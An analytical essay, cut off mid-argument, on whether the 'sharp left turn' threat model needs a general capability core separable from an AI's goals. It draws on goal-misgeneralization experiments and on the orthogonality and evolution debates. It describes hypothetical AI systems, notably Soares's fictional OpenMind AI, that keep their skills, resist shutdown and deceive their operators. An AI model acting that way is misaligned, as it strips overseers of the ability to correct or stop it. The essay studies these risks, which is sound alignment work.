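# Does the sharp left turn argument need a general capability core separable from goals?

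## What the sharp left turn argument predicts

The sharp left turn is a predicted point in AI development when an AI's capabilities carry over far beyond the situations it was trained in, but its alignment, the match between its aims and its developers' intentions, does not. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, set out the argument in 2022. If they are right, a developer can train an AI to be helpful and accept shutdown, confirm by testing that the training worked, and still lose control of the AI once it becomes more able. Other researchers have disputed the prediction ever since. Much of the dispute concerns a "core" of general intelligence, a single way of forming beliefs and choosing actions that would underlie an AI's skills in every domain, whatever its goals.

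### Training and what lies beyond it

Current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are called weights. Engineers feed the network examples and measure how wrong its outputs are, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, which is called the loss.

Google's *Linear regression*, part of an introductory course, describes a small model that predicts a car's fuel efficiency, in miles per gallon, as 34 − 4.6 × (weight in thousands of pounds). For a car that weighs 2,370 pounds, the model predicts 23.1. The car actually gets 24, so the loss, measured as the square of the difference, is 0.81. Training adjusts the two numbers, 34 and −4.6, to make the average loss over all the cars in the data as low as possible.

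A language model works on the same principle, with billions of weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next word of a text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a second stage, post-training, in which developers refine the model. They do this partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding the outputs they want and penalising those they don't. Developers do much of the work of making a model behave well at this stage.

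The loss depends only on the model's outputs during training, so two models that give the same outputs there get the same loss, however differently they would behave elsewhere. Even the car formula can fit well in one range and fail outside it. It does reasonably well for ordinary cars, which weigh between 2,000 and 5,000 pounds, but gives minus 2.8 miles per gallon for an 8,000-pound vehicle.

Outside its training, an AI that acts can lose its skill, or it can keep the skill and use it for the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them, and alignment as its propensity to use those capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. These definitions don't require capabilities and alignment to rise and fall together, so researchers can score them separately.

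Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a simple video game, CoinRun. The agent (the program playing the game) starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. The researchers measured how often the agent died or got stuck, which is a failure of capability, and how often it missed the coin but still reached the end, which they call goal misgeneralization.

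They also give a formal test. Let *R* be the reward that the developers intended and *τ* the agent's path through the new environment. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little *R* there and, on average, p_agt(*τ*) > p_dev(*τ*), meaning that the path is more probable if the agent is pursuing some reward than if it is a mechanism pursuing none. Training may do little to determine which reward that is, as a maze experiment in the same paper shows. The team trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, so "yellow" and "line" earned the same reward in training. When the agent was then offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

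In CoinRun, the agent became far better at going after the coin when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. A second team repeated the original result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level would pursue coins placed anywhere. So the wrong goal came from a gap in the training data, which a modest amount of variety closed.

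### Soares's prediction

Soares expects a problem that is much harder to fix. In *A central AI alignment problem* (June 2022), he guesses that at some point some team will have an AI that works well so far outside its training that it masters fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, well enough to threaten the whole world more or less single-handedly. It would probably need no explicit training for its most skilled feats. "In the same stroke", he writes, its alignment will turn out to be shallow and will fail to carry over. He gives no date, and he describes the passage as a flat summary of his view rather than an argument for it.

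The post elaborates on a point in Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe, as Steven Byrnes (2025) notes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. Yudkowsky's version of the prediction is "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." Byrnes also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. He thinks the two sides disagree partly because they assume different amounts of autonomy and supervision for future AIs, and he mostly agrees with the pessimists.

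Soares thinks this problem comes before two others, which are pointing a capable AI at a chosen objective and keeping it correctable, so that it accepts shutdown and leaves most of the world alone. He uses a puzzle from Yudkowsky to show what solving both would require: get an AI to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the level of cells, and then do nothing else. Copying the cells takes great capability. Using that capability to copy a strawberry, out of everything else the AI could do, shows that its makers can direct it, and stopping afterwards shows that it has learned restraint.

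He illustrates the prediction with a fictional team, OpenMind. The team trains AIs in many video games and simulated environments and finds it easy to make them pursue objectives that the operators describe in English. For shutdown training, it uses a range of simple and clever methods to teach the AIs to let certain "operator-designated" characters remove them from a game. For low-impact training, it uses other techniques to stop them from strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft. The AIs also learn to give correct answers to moral dilemmas. The team concludes that it got lucky and that alignment was easy.

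Then one system goes through the sharp left turn. Its capabilities improve quickly outside the training environments, and some of what OpenMind taught it still works well. For example, the team had trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and it still doesn't. But the shutdown training fails, and the system now tries to avoid shutdown and deceives its operators when deception helps.

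In the story, the system keeps what it learned about accurate belief but loses what the same training taught it about restraint. Soares's explanation is that many kinds of training push a system towards the same good habits of thought, while nothing comparable pushes its goal towards the one its developers want. He calls the goal a "free parameter". He also relies on a comparison with human evolution.

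Varied training fixed the CoinRun agent, but it does not help in Soares's story, where OpenMind uses many environments and many methods. One could reply that this was the wrong kind of variety, because an AI that has faced shutdown only inside games, from characters its trainers put there, has never had the chance to prevent a real one. However, no developer can safely give an AI that chance for practice, which is a large part of why the prediction worries people. The story illustrates the prediction but does not prove it by itself.

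Soares means an intelligence that is "general enough to be dangerous", which is broader than recursive self-improvement, the scenario in which an AI rewrites itself to be smarter and uses each gain to rewrite itself again. He allows that recursive self-improvement is one way the sharp left turn could happen, but points out that humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

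Language models learn to answer moral questions about as well as they learn to answer any others, and Soares states in advance that he does not count this as evidence against his view. OpenMind's AIs could answer them too. Answering correctly is a capability, while the prediction is about what a system will aim at. Yudkowsky draws a similar line in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. When he calls alignment difficult, he does not mean that it is hard to get satisfactory arguments about moral dilemmas. He would settle for an AI that does not kill literally everyone.

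Soares says a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind by undermining his model. He can also imagine AIs passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he cannot specify the thresholds beforehand and only hopes to recognise them. A full superintelligence that never took the turn would convince him, but too late to be useful. He admits that this is inconvenient. Most of the early evidence he expects has already appeared, so people who doubt him now will probably continue to.

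Soares took the same position three years later, in an October 2025 Clearer Thinking interview titled *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* The host, Spencer Greenberg, pressed him on how much better behaved chatbots had become between GPT-3 and GPT-5. Soares answered that two theories predict this improvement. One is that developers are learning to give AIs the right aims, and the other is that AIs have odd aims that happen to overlap with the right ones during training. Good behaviour therefore doesn't favour either theory, so he looks to edge cases. When asked, chatbots say that someone with symptoms of psychosis should be told to get some sleep, but in real conversations with such people they have done something else.

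This is a little too convenient, because if such lapses raise the odds that AIs have odd aims, their absence must lower those odds at least slightly. But Soares has a point that the effect may be slight, since observing today's systems does little to distinguish between theories that make the same predictions about them. The case for the prediction then rests mainly on the reasons for expecting capabilities to generalize further than alignment, and the general capability core is one of those reasons.

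### Three claims and a core

Two months after Soares's post, *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, August 2022) divided the prediction into three claims.

1. Capabilities will carry over to many domains. Some AI will do impressive things in areas for which nobody trained or tuned it. The argument needs this because no developer is going to train an AI directly to disempower humanity. An AI able to do so would have to get there on skills that it learned for other purposes.
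2. Alignment techniques that used to work will fail during this transition. Developers would need techniques of a different kind, because the AI now gets its capability from something new or has jumped to a qualitatively higher level.
3. Humans will not be able to prevent the transition or align the AI as it happens. Either they fail to notice, because events move too fast or because nobody is paying attention, or they notice and cannot make enough progress in time.

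They add two optional claims to the first, which would increase the danger but aren't required for the threat. Capabilities might carry over in all domains at the same time, and this might happen in a discrete jump rather than continuously. They say a jump could happen if an AI improves steadily at many skills that are all held back by one missing piece, such as an understanding of its own place in the world and of how its training works, and then acquires that piece.

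A sharp left turn could be gradual. If an AI outgrew its training in one field after another over several years, and people failed to respond, all three claims would still hold. The word "sharp" suggests a jump, as does much of Soares's phrasing, but the short definition in *Sharp Left Turn*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where Soares published his post, doesn't mention speed. Smooth progress in AI therefore doesn't refute the argument, though it would give people more time to notice and would weaken the third claim.

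For the first claim, Krakovna and colleagues record the argument that general intelligence has a "core", one way of revising beliefs and choosing actions that works better than any other. They take this argument from Yudkowsky's list and label any account of what the core consists of as speculation. Their candidates include maximising expected utility (choosing the action with the best average outcome, as measured by the agent's own goals) and, more loosely, "doing things for reasons". The core is also relevant to the second claim, where one argument is that alignment, unlike general intelligence, has no simple core. The third claim concerns human coordination and does not depend on the core.

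Skill and goal can split without a general capability core. The CoinRun agent could play only one game and had little or no general intelligence, yet its skill carried over to the altered levels when its goal did not. Soares makes a stronger prediction, that skill will extend across most of science and engineering and that restraints will fail by default even after long and varied training. An AI might have no core, only many separate skills, each tied to the kind of situation in which it was learned. Or it might have a core so mixed with its goals that nobody could change the goals without changing the abilities. Does Soares's prediction still follow if either is true of the AIs people build?

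## Which steps of the argument need a general core

Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares sets out the argument as a list of premises, so we have to reconstruct it before we can tell which steps need a general core. Yudkowsky spreads it over items 21 to 24 of his list of reasons for pessimism, and Soares presents it in a few paragraphs of metaphor.

### The argument in the original texts

Item 21 of Yudkowsky's list *AGI Ruin* starts from a difference between beliefs and goals. If a network has a false belief or a bad way of forming beliefs, its predictions fail, the loss goes up, and training corrects the fault. Questions such as what the environment is like therefore have something like a single answer, and training pushes systems towards it. Training doesn't correct a wrong goal as long as the goal produces the right behaviour in training, as the CoinRun agent's did.

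Yudkowsky and Soares give this contrast a mathematical basis in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose an AI thinks that something has an 80% chance of happening. If its trainers reward it in proportion to the probability it gave to whatever then happens, an honest report earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. (The companion gives 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) A report of 100% earns 0.8, so exaggeration pays. Trainers avoid this by rewarding the logarithm of the probability instead. A report of *q* then earns, on average,

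0.8 ln *q* + 0.2 ln(1 − *q*),

which is highest at exactly *q* = 0.8. An honest 80% averages −0.50, while a report of 99% averages −0.93. Under a rule like this, good predictors with the same information end up making much the same predictions. Goals have no such rule. Two generals can be equally skilled and fight on opposite sides. "Accuracy converges; steering does not", as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, where steering means acting so as to bring about some outcome.

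This result is about a system's answers, not how it produces them. Two networks could make the same forecasts through very different internal processes, and one might even be a bundle, a system made of many context-specific skills with no single mechanism behind them. So the contrast between beliefs and goals doesn't require a core.

Yudkowsky introduces the core in item 22 of his list, where he asserts that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why complicated thinking machines work, and why general intelligence exists at all rather than many unrelated special-purpose solutions. He says this structure works in any environment with plenty of regularity, which is why humans could walk on the Moon. He sees no similar core of alignment, and certainly not one that training would find easily. From these two claims he concludes that capabilities will generalize further than alignment.

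Items 23 and 24 concern corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction and shutdown. An AI can't fetch coffee if somebody has switched it off, so a good planner has a reason to prevent being switched off, whatever its goal. Yudkowsky and his colleagues tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without actively trying to get shut down. He compares making an AI corrigible to training a system on arithmetic until it learns the common structure of arithmetic, then teaching it that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. The exception may hold on the training problems, but he thinks it is very likely to fail on problems very different from those.

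Yudkowsky thinks the core is compatible with most goals but tends to make an AI resist shutdown. He therefore expects both obvious approaches to alignment to fail. Developers could try to give an AI exactly the values they want it to have, but he thinks these are too complicated to get right on the first attempt. They could instead try to make it corrigible, so that it accepts correction and shutdown, but the core would make this harder.

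Soares describes good capabilities as an "attractor well", a dip that anything nearby tends to roll into. In his account, the habits of thought that many kinds of training teach share a simple logical structure, much as facts about bags of apples share the laws of arithmetic. The well doesn't determine the AI's goal, and alignment has no equally strong well of its own. As the AI slides down, it also acquires reasons to keep itself running, and Soares expects these to "steamroll" the reflexes it learned about shutdown and low impact. He adds that an AI needn't slide very far, since humans are better than chimpanzees at an enormous number of things even though human thinking is far from perfectly orderly.

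### The premises, and what each one needs

The word "core" runs together three properties, and the argument doesn't use all of them at every step. Unity means that one mechanism underlies many skills, so that they improve and carry over together. Separability means that a system's goals can change while its abilities stay as they are. Convergence means that many different kinds of training lead to the same core. (Instrumental convergence is something else: the thesis that agents with very different goals will pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources.) With these terms, the argument looks like this:

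1. Training corrects false beliefs and bad reasoning, but not a goal that gives good behaviour in training and bad behaviour elsewhere. (Needs none of the three.)
2. One simple structure underlies skill in many domains, so an AI that has it can succeed in domains very unlike its training. (Needs unity.)
3. Many kinds of training, if developers push them far enough, produce that structure. (Needs convergence.)
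4. The structure can serve almost any goal, so gains in ability leave the goal open. (Needs separability, at least as Soares words it.)
5. Nothing equally strong pulls an AI's goal towards the one its developers intend. (Needs none of the three.)
6. For almost any goal, a capable planner does better if it avoids shutdown and interference. (Needs none of the three.)
7. As the planning reaches new domains, it overrides the restraints that the AI learned in training and leaves its abilities intact. (Needs unity and separability.)

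Conclusion: at some point, an AI's capabilities will carry over far beyond its training, and its alignment will not.

The sixth premise assumes that the AI plans, meaning that it compares actions by their likely results, and that it can take its own shutdown into account. But a fairly narrow planner could do both without a single mechanism behind all its skills.

The steamrolling premise requires much more, and Yudkowsky's own arithmetic example shows why. It is hard to make a program that adds by carrying digits answer 555 to 222 + 222, because that answer conflicts with the procedure it uses for every other sum. If the program instead looks up each sum in a stored table, anyone can change that one entry to 555, and it will stay that way without affecting the others. So an AI's restraints conflict with a general mechanism, as the false sum does in the first program, only if the same planning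 that designs the AI's experiments also covers its off switch.

Separability matters because the prediction is about an AI that loses its restraints but keeps its skills. Suppose an AI has learned to check with its operators as part of how it manages long projects. If it stops checking, it may also manage projects worse, and developers would then face a less capable AI rather than an equally capable one that they can't control. In Soares's story, the AI loses its restraints without becoming less capable.

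The claim that no alignment well exists is open to doubt on other grounds. Learning what people value might be a fairly simple process, and an AI that models people well will presumably learn it. Soares would answer, as with the moral dilemmas, that knowing what people value is a capability and doesn't ensure that the AI acts on it. This dispute is about what training rewards, and it doesn't depend on whether there is a general core.

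### A core and a bundle in symbols

In the purest case of a separable core, an AI in situation *x* chooses the action

*a*\* = argmax over *a* of Σ<sub>*s*</sub> P<sub>*M*</sub>(*s* | *x*, *a*) · *U*(*s*).

Here *M* is the AI's model of the world, which gives the probability of each outcome *s* if the AI takes action *a*. *U* is its utility function, which gives the value of each outcome to the AI. The planner multiplies the two for each outcome, adds up the results to get each action's expected value, and picks the action with the highest total.

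A robot at a junction can go left or right. According to *M*, going left leads to the kitchen with probability 0.9 and to the robot's charger with probability 0.1, while going right leads to the kitchen with probability 0.2 and to the charger with probability 0.8. If *U* is 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the charger, left scores 0.9 and right scores 0.2, so the robot goes left. Swapping the two values of *U* changes the scores to 0.1 for left and 0.8 for right, so the robot goes right. *M* and the planner have not changed. The robot knows the building as well as before, and it will now head for the charger from every other junction too.

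In a bundle, the probability that the system takes action *a* in situation *x* is

P(*a* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) · *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a* | *x*).

Each *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is a skill, a learned way of responding that gives every action some probability. The weights *w*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) add up to 1 and depend on the context, so a skill can dominate in one kind of situation and have no effect in another. None of the terms is *U*. Such a robot might have one habit of turning left at this junction in the morning and another of turning right when its battery is low. It gets to the kitchen about as reliably as the first robot, but an engineer who wants to send it to the charger instead can't do so with a single change, because she has to retrain the habit or its weight at each junction.

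An observer can always invent a utility function for a bundle, for example one that gives 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. That doesn't help the engineer, because the invented function isn't a part she can replace. The companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Roughly, the theorem is that anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had probabilities and a utility function. That utility function need not be a replaceable part either, because the theorem only describes a pattern of choices. A bundle could fit the pattern without containing *U* if training had refined its skills enough.

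Separability is a matter of degree, and real systems may well fall in between. Even with a clean planner, what *M* covers depends on what the AI had reason to learn. A robot that has only ever fetched coffee may know the kitchen in detail but hardly know the chargers. If *U* is swapped for a goal that involves the chargers, the robot will perform badly until it learns about them. Yudkowsky and Soares make the related point that predicting well already involves steering, because a mind has to design experiments and decide what to think about next.

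The first formula also gives no reason to expect a bad *U*. A developer who could write down the right *U* and put it in place would find a separable core much easier to align than a bundle. Separability is a problem for alignment only if training doesn't determine *U* and nobody knows how to set it directly.

### Four kinds of system

A system can have unity without separability, or the reverse:

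| | Goals can change while abilities stay | Goals and abilities are entangled |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism behind many skills | A general planner that takes its goal as an input | A general reasoner whose wishes colour its beliefs |
| Many separate skills | A range of AI services that people direct | A cat |

The planner comes from a 2021 exchange between Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky about the difficulty of alignment. Ngo, an AI researcher who was more optimistic than Yudkowsky, described a system that receives a situation and a goal and produces a plan leading from one to the other. It could plan equally well for a different goal. Ngo suggested that such a system might be safer if it only ever considered hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky granted that it might be somewhat safer, but replied that anyone who gave it the real world as its hypothetical situation would have the dangerous planner,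 without changing anything inside the system.

The companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses an example from Aesop that can be extended to illustrate the general reasoner with entangled goals. A fox jumps for some grapes, misses, and decides that they were probably sour. If he later turns down the same grapes when they are within easy reach, his earlier failure has distorted his belief about them, and he misses a meal. A mind could use a single mechanism to reason like this about everything. Changing what it wanted would then also change what it believed, and so what it could do. Yudkowsky and Soares treat such distortions as inefficiencies, so a mind that works well should have few of them. This gives them a reason to expect separability in very capable AIs, provided that training removes the inefficiencies.

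The idea of these services comes from Eric Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler expected AI to advance as a growing range of services, including services that develop new ones, and contrasted this with a single opaque agent that improves itself. Together the services could do almost anything, but no single mechanism would underlie them all, and people could give each service a new task without rebuilding it.

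Yudkowsky used the cat as an example when he and Ngo discussed where in its brain the goal-seeking happens. He thought cats probably don't have a general planner with an imagination. In his account, when a cat fails to catch a mouse, small parts throughout its brain get adjusted, and the cat later looks up the adjusted patterns. These patterns all point towards catching mice because past failures shaped them, even if no part of the cat is searching for a mouse-catching plan at that moment. Changing one setting would not make such a cat equally good at catching fish.

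The sharp left turn argument describes the planner in the top left of the table. But Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue that capability is unified and that goals can vary freely, and a trained AI could have one general mechanism and still be more like the fox than the planner.

### The orthogonality thesis

The freedom of goals is easily confused with separability because the well-known orthogonality thesis sounds like both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in 2012. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes his statement that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's examples of such goals are counting grains of sand and maximising the number of paperclips.

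The orthogonality thesis is that for almost any level of ability and any goal, some possible mind has both. Separability is a property of a particular mind, which has it if it could exchange its goal for another and remain as able as it was. Orthogonality can hold for systems that lack this property. For example, two systems that are bundles of skills could be equally capable but have quite different values built into those skills, so that nobody could turn one into the other without retraining most of it.

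Neither of them shows which goals training is likely to produce. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses people who worry about AI of a "switcheroo", in which they defend the possibility of a hostile AI and then argue as though they had shown it to be likely. This charge doesn't really fit MIRI's current writing. The *Instrumental Convergence* page of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says what is possible in principle and then claims separately that, in practice, current methods can lead to a huge variety of goals that researchers can hardly predict or shape. Yudkowsky's list likewise concludes from orthogonality only that AIs are not automatically nice, and treats the difficulty of alignment as a further problem.

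Soares's "free parameter" is more ambiguous. It could mean that equally capable AIs might have different goals (orthogonality), or that one could change a given AI's goal without changing the rest of the AI. Only the second reading needs separability. The first may be enough to support the prediction that an AI's goal won't improve as its abilities do, as long as training doesn't select between goals that look the same during training.

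### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon think that the wider case for AI risk is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct it as an argument from two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept the first premise if "intelligence" means general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. They accept the second if it means instrumental intelligence, skill at finding the means to a given end.

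Müller and Cannon also think that using a single meaning of "intelligence" throughout wouldn't repair the argument. If the word always means general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because a generally intelligent being could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do. Using only the instrumental meaning makes the danger doubtful instead. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human, but it can't represent anything outside the game. To threaten anyone, a program like it would have to reason about the wider world and work out, for example, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved version that can conclude that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but supposedly can't conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find this distinction arbitrary.

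Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its goals, but argues that it would judge any other goal by its present one. An AI that maximises paperclips would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which will usually be the goal it already has. An exception is if a more powerful AI offers it a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips for adopting the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threatens to smash it and every paperclip in reach if it refuses. The AI would then change its goal for the sake of paperclips. Häggström also rejects the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, because this is false for an AI whose utility is Go victories, and a more intelligent AI would be less likely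 to believe it. He allows that objective moral truths, if they exist, could complicate matters, and leaves that question unsettled.

This is a good reply for the AI he describes, which has one definite goal and consults it. In the first formula, changing *U* is one more action that the planner evaluates using its present *U*. A bundle has no *U*. If it reflects, it does so with whichever skills the context brings up, and the result could depend on where the reflection started. Häggström comes close to this case when he says that humans may not have final goals at all. He attributes our flexibility about goals to confusion rather than greater intelligence, and he may be right. But if trained AIs share the confusion, then Müller and Cannon's question about what reflection would do to their goals is open again. Reflection wouldn't necessarily improve the goals, and Soares could fairly say that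 an AI rethinking its aims is one more way for alignment to fail to carry over.

### How literally the authors mean it

In their longer discussions, Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that one could locate a "core" in a network. In his 2021 exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that humans contain "fragments of consequentialism", where consequentialism means selecting actions by their outcomes. He said these fragments interact to approximate full consequentialism, and that people are effective only to the extent that the fragments do so. He warned against concluding that a brain contains no consequentialism because none can be found in any single neuron. In his view, the danger comes from the strength of the search, not the details of the searcher. His example is a mindless, malfunctioning time machine that outputs whatever will in fact lead to the most paperclips. He thinks it would be just as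 deadly, because it is a fact about the world that certain actions lead to more paperclips.

The companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares intelligence to engines. A rocket engine and an electric motor have little in common inside, but we call both engines because of what they do. Similarly, the stock market predicts and the chess program Stockfish steers, though their inner workings are very different. Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly deny that real AIs have cleanly separated modules for prediction and steering. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) likewise defines goal-oriented behaviour by its effects, as persistently changing the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome, with or without anything like human desires. It also maintains that the machinery that could make a superintelligence dangerous is the same machinery that makes it work, so developers will find no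 separate "badness" circuits to remove. In MIRI's view, then, an AI's goals may vary freely, but its tendency to push past obstacles is part of its competence.

This means that Yudkowsky and Soares don't have to worry much if researchers open up a network and find nothing that looks like a core. But the looser definition only describes the work a system does, and a system with any internal structure could do that work. The table of sums gives the answer to every sum in it, but can't help with a sum that isn't listed. An AI's skills will carry over together only if the AI uses the same machinery for many of them, and a description of the work doesn't show that it does.

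Yudkowsky has a separate argument for unity. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, he argues that hard problems involve many subproblems, and that an easy way to solve them all is to use patterns that overlap and fit together. He expects many search processes to find such patterns before they find a separate solution for each subproblem. He usually illustrates this by saying that nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but lacks the basic ability to drive blue ones. He also took some encouragement from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The economist Robin Hanson had expected AI to need training in many specific domains, but GPT-3 generalised more than even Yudkowsky had argued it should. But Yudkowsky also described GPT-3 as a mass of memorised shallow patterns, which is close to a bundle, and allowed that a shallow system might prove the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory,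 by memorising enough patterns of proof. So he doesn't think that every impressive AI must have a core.

Ngo replied that people who don't know how different abilities work tend to lump them together as one thing. Yudkowsky agreed that this bias exists, and gave the example that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would assume any thinking being should be able to both see and hear. Ngo expected AIs to lack abilities that nobody had trained. An AI that had learned to run experiments over a few hours or days might lose track of what it was doing over a month, because it lacked long-term memory. Yudkowsky responded with the example of TransformerXL, a language model that, as he recalled, had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by this tenfold increase, but said that a hundredfold increase would surprise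 him a little.

People still disagree about whether chemistry, programming and persuasion are related in the way that red and blue cars are. The car example can't settle this, because paint makes no difference to driving. A wiki entry, *General intelligence*, defends the idea that some central set of abilities lets humans learn far more than chimpanzees can, and that an AI might become much more general on acquiring it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper, describes general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, and denies that this is a unified capacity. It predicts that AIs will combine superhuman performance in some areas with surprising errors in others, sometimes within a single field. If AIs remain like this, general intelligence is not unified, but that doesn't count against the orthogonality thesis.

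*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* defends convergence more directly. It argues that a few simple requirements on reasoning uniquely determine the axioms of probability, and that a system that departs from them works very badly, so the structure of reality may permit only one way of implementing some abilities. The example supports a weaker conclusion, because the axioms determine which sets of beliefs are consistent but not how a program computes probabilities. Many methods can compute the same probabilities, with different strengths and different failures on unfamiliar problems. We would need evidence about what optimisation actually finds to conclude that systems that meet the same standard of good reasoning also share a mechanism. The evidence of this kind that Yudkowsky and Soares cite most often is the evolution of humans.

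## Whether human evolution is evidence for a core

Natural selection is the only process we know of that has produced a general intelligence, so a character in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about alignment, keeps returning to it. Selection favours genes that raise inclusive genetic fitness. This is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism gets into the next generation, by having children and by helping relatives who carry the same genes. A child has half of a parent's genes and a niece has a quarter of her aunt's, so helping a sister raise two extra daughters counts as much as having one extra child.

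Yudkowsky and Soares draw lessons about both capability and goals from this history. Soares points out that humans reached the Moon without many generations of selection for rocket engineering. With machines, humans now beat every other animal on airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. But selection for fitness did not produce minds that care about fitness. Yudkowsky notes in an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, that nobody had the concept before the 20th century. Apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good, and they can't reason about genes. Humans can reason about genes, but they also invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

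Soares adds that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, while hardly anyone wants to stop enjoying good meals and eat only as much as reproduction requires. He takes this as an example of his attractor well and its free parameter, because the abilities improved while the goal stayed wherever it happened to be. The comparison with human evolution is still central to MIRI's case. The critical essay *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* identifies it as the main argument of the fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

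On this reading, human evolution supports every property of a core. Humans reached the Moon with brains that evolved among foragers, which suggests unity. Evolution produced such a brain without foresight, which suggests convergence. People also use new abilities to satisfy old drives, as when they use condoms to have sex without reproducing, and this looks like separability. But both the Moon landing and contraception may have other explanations.

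### Culture and the speed of the jump

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, agrees that humans went through a sharp left turn, but he thinks the cause was specific to evolution. An animal learns throughout its life, while its species changes only slightly from one generation to the next. What the animal learned is lost when it dies, because only its genes pass to its young. Human culture got around this limit by letting people teach their children some of what they have learned, so each generation can start from where the last one stopped.

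Pope estimates that if a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns, learning would still build up about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. Brains could therefore have improved smoothly for millions of years without much visible effect, until their learning began to accumulate and progress suddenly sped up.

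Pope argues that AI developers have no such bottleneck to remove. To recreate it, they would have to build a system whose inner learning process takes about a billion steps for every step of the outer one, then delete nearly everything the inner process has learned before starting again. Researchers have tried training with an inner and an outer loop, but one well-known method used only 10 to 40 times more compute in the inner loop, and later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of that. Developers get better results by putting their compute into one large training run. So AI training does not waste a vast amount of learning that a future AI could begin to keep. Pope concludes that developers can learn nothing about their own systems from the effects of evolution's bottleneck.

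Pope explains the breadth of human ability similarly. Science kept giving people data from new domains to learn from, so he sees no reason to expect an AI to suddenly become much more general unless its training data broadens to match. This considerably weakens the Moon landing as evidence for unity. Evolution hadn't selected the engineers for rocketry, but they had studied it for years. It would not be surprising if an AI could design rockets after similar training.

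However, somebody had to work out the rocketry that the others studied, and culture only helps a brain that can absorb it. A chimpanzee raised among engineers does not learn engineering. Other species can also pass on some learning, since many young animals imitate their parents. If passing on a little more was so valuable, it is odd that only one lineage took full advantage of it. Perhaps human brains had already changed in some other way that made long chains of teaching worthwhile. Pope explains well why human progress was fast once culture took hold, but less well why it took hold only in humans.

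### How much one jump can show

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, thinks Pope's conditions for a repeat of what happened in human evolution are far too strict. He argues that an inner learning process doesn't need a billion times more optimisation than the outer one to get out of control, as long as it is better at the things that matter. He adds that this can happen whether or not anyone created the inner process deliberately.

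Pope had left open two routes to very fast AI progress. AIs might do AI research, or seek out new training data that gives them useful abilities. Mowshowitz finds both very similar to human culture, in which people work out better ways to train other people and create material to teach their children. If AIs did the same at the speed of software, with many copies working in parallel, he thinks they could go from accelerating research to vast superintelligence within a few years.

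Mowshowitz also considers a hypothetical history in which civilisation took millions of years of steady progress to get this far and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He argues that we would surely then be more optimistic about AI, and that if such a history would be evidence against a sharp left turn, our actual history must be evidence for one.

Pope's comment on the response puts the disagreement in terms of probability. Let *J* be the human jump and *G* the hypothesis that general features of optimisation cause such jumps in many settings, including AI. By Bayes' rule, someone who learns of *J* should update as follows:

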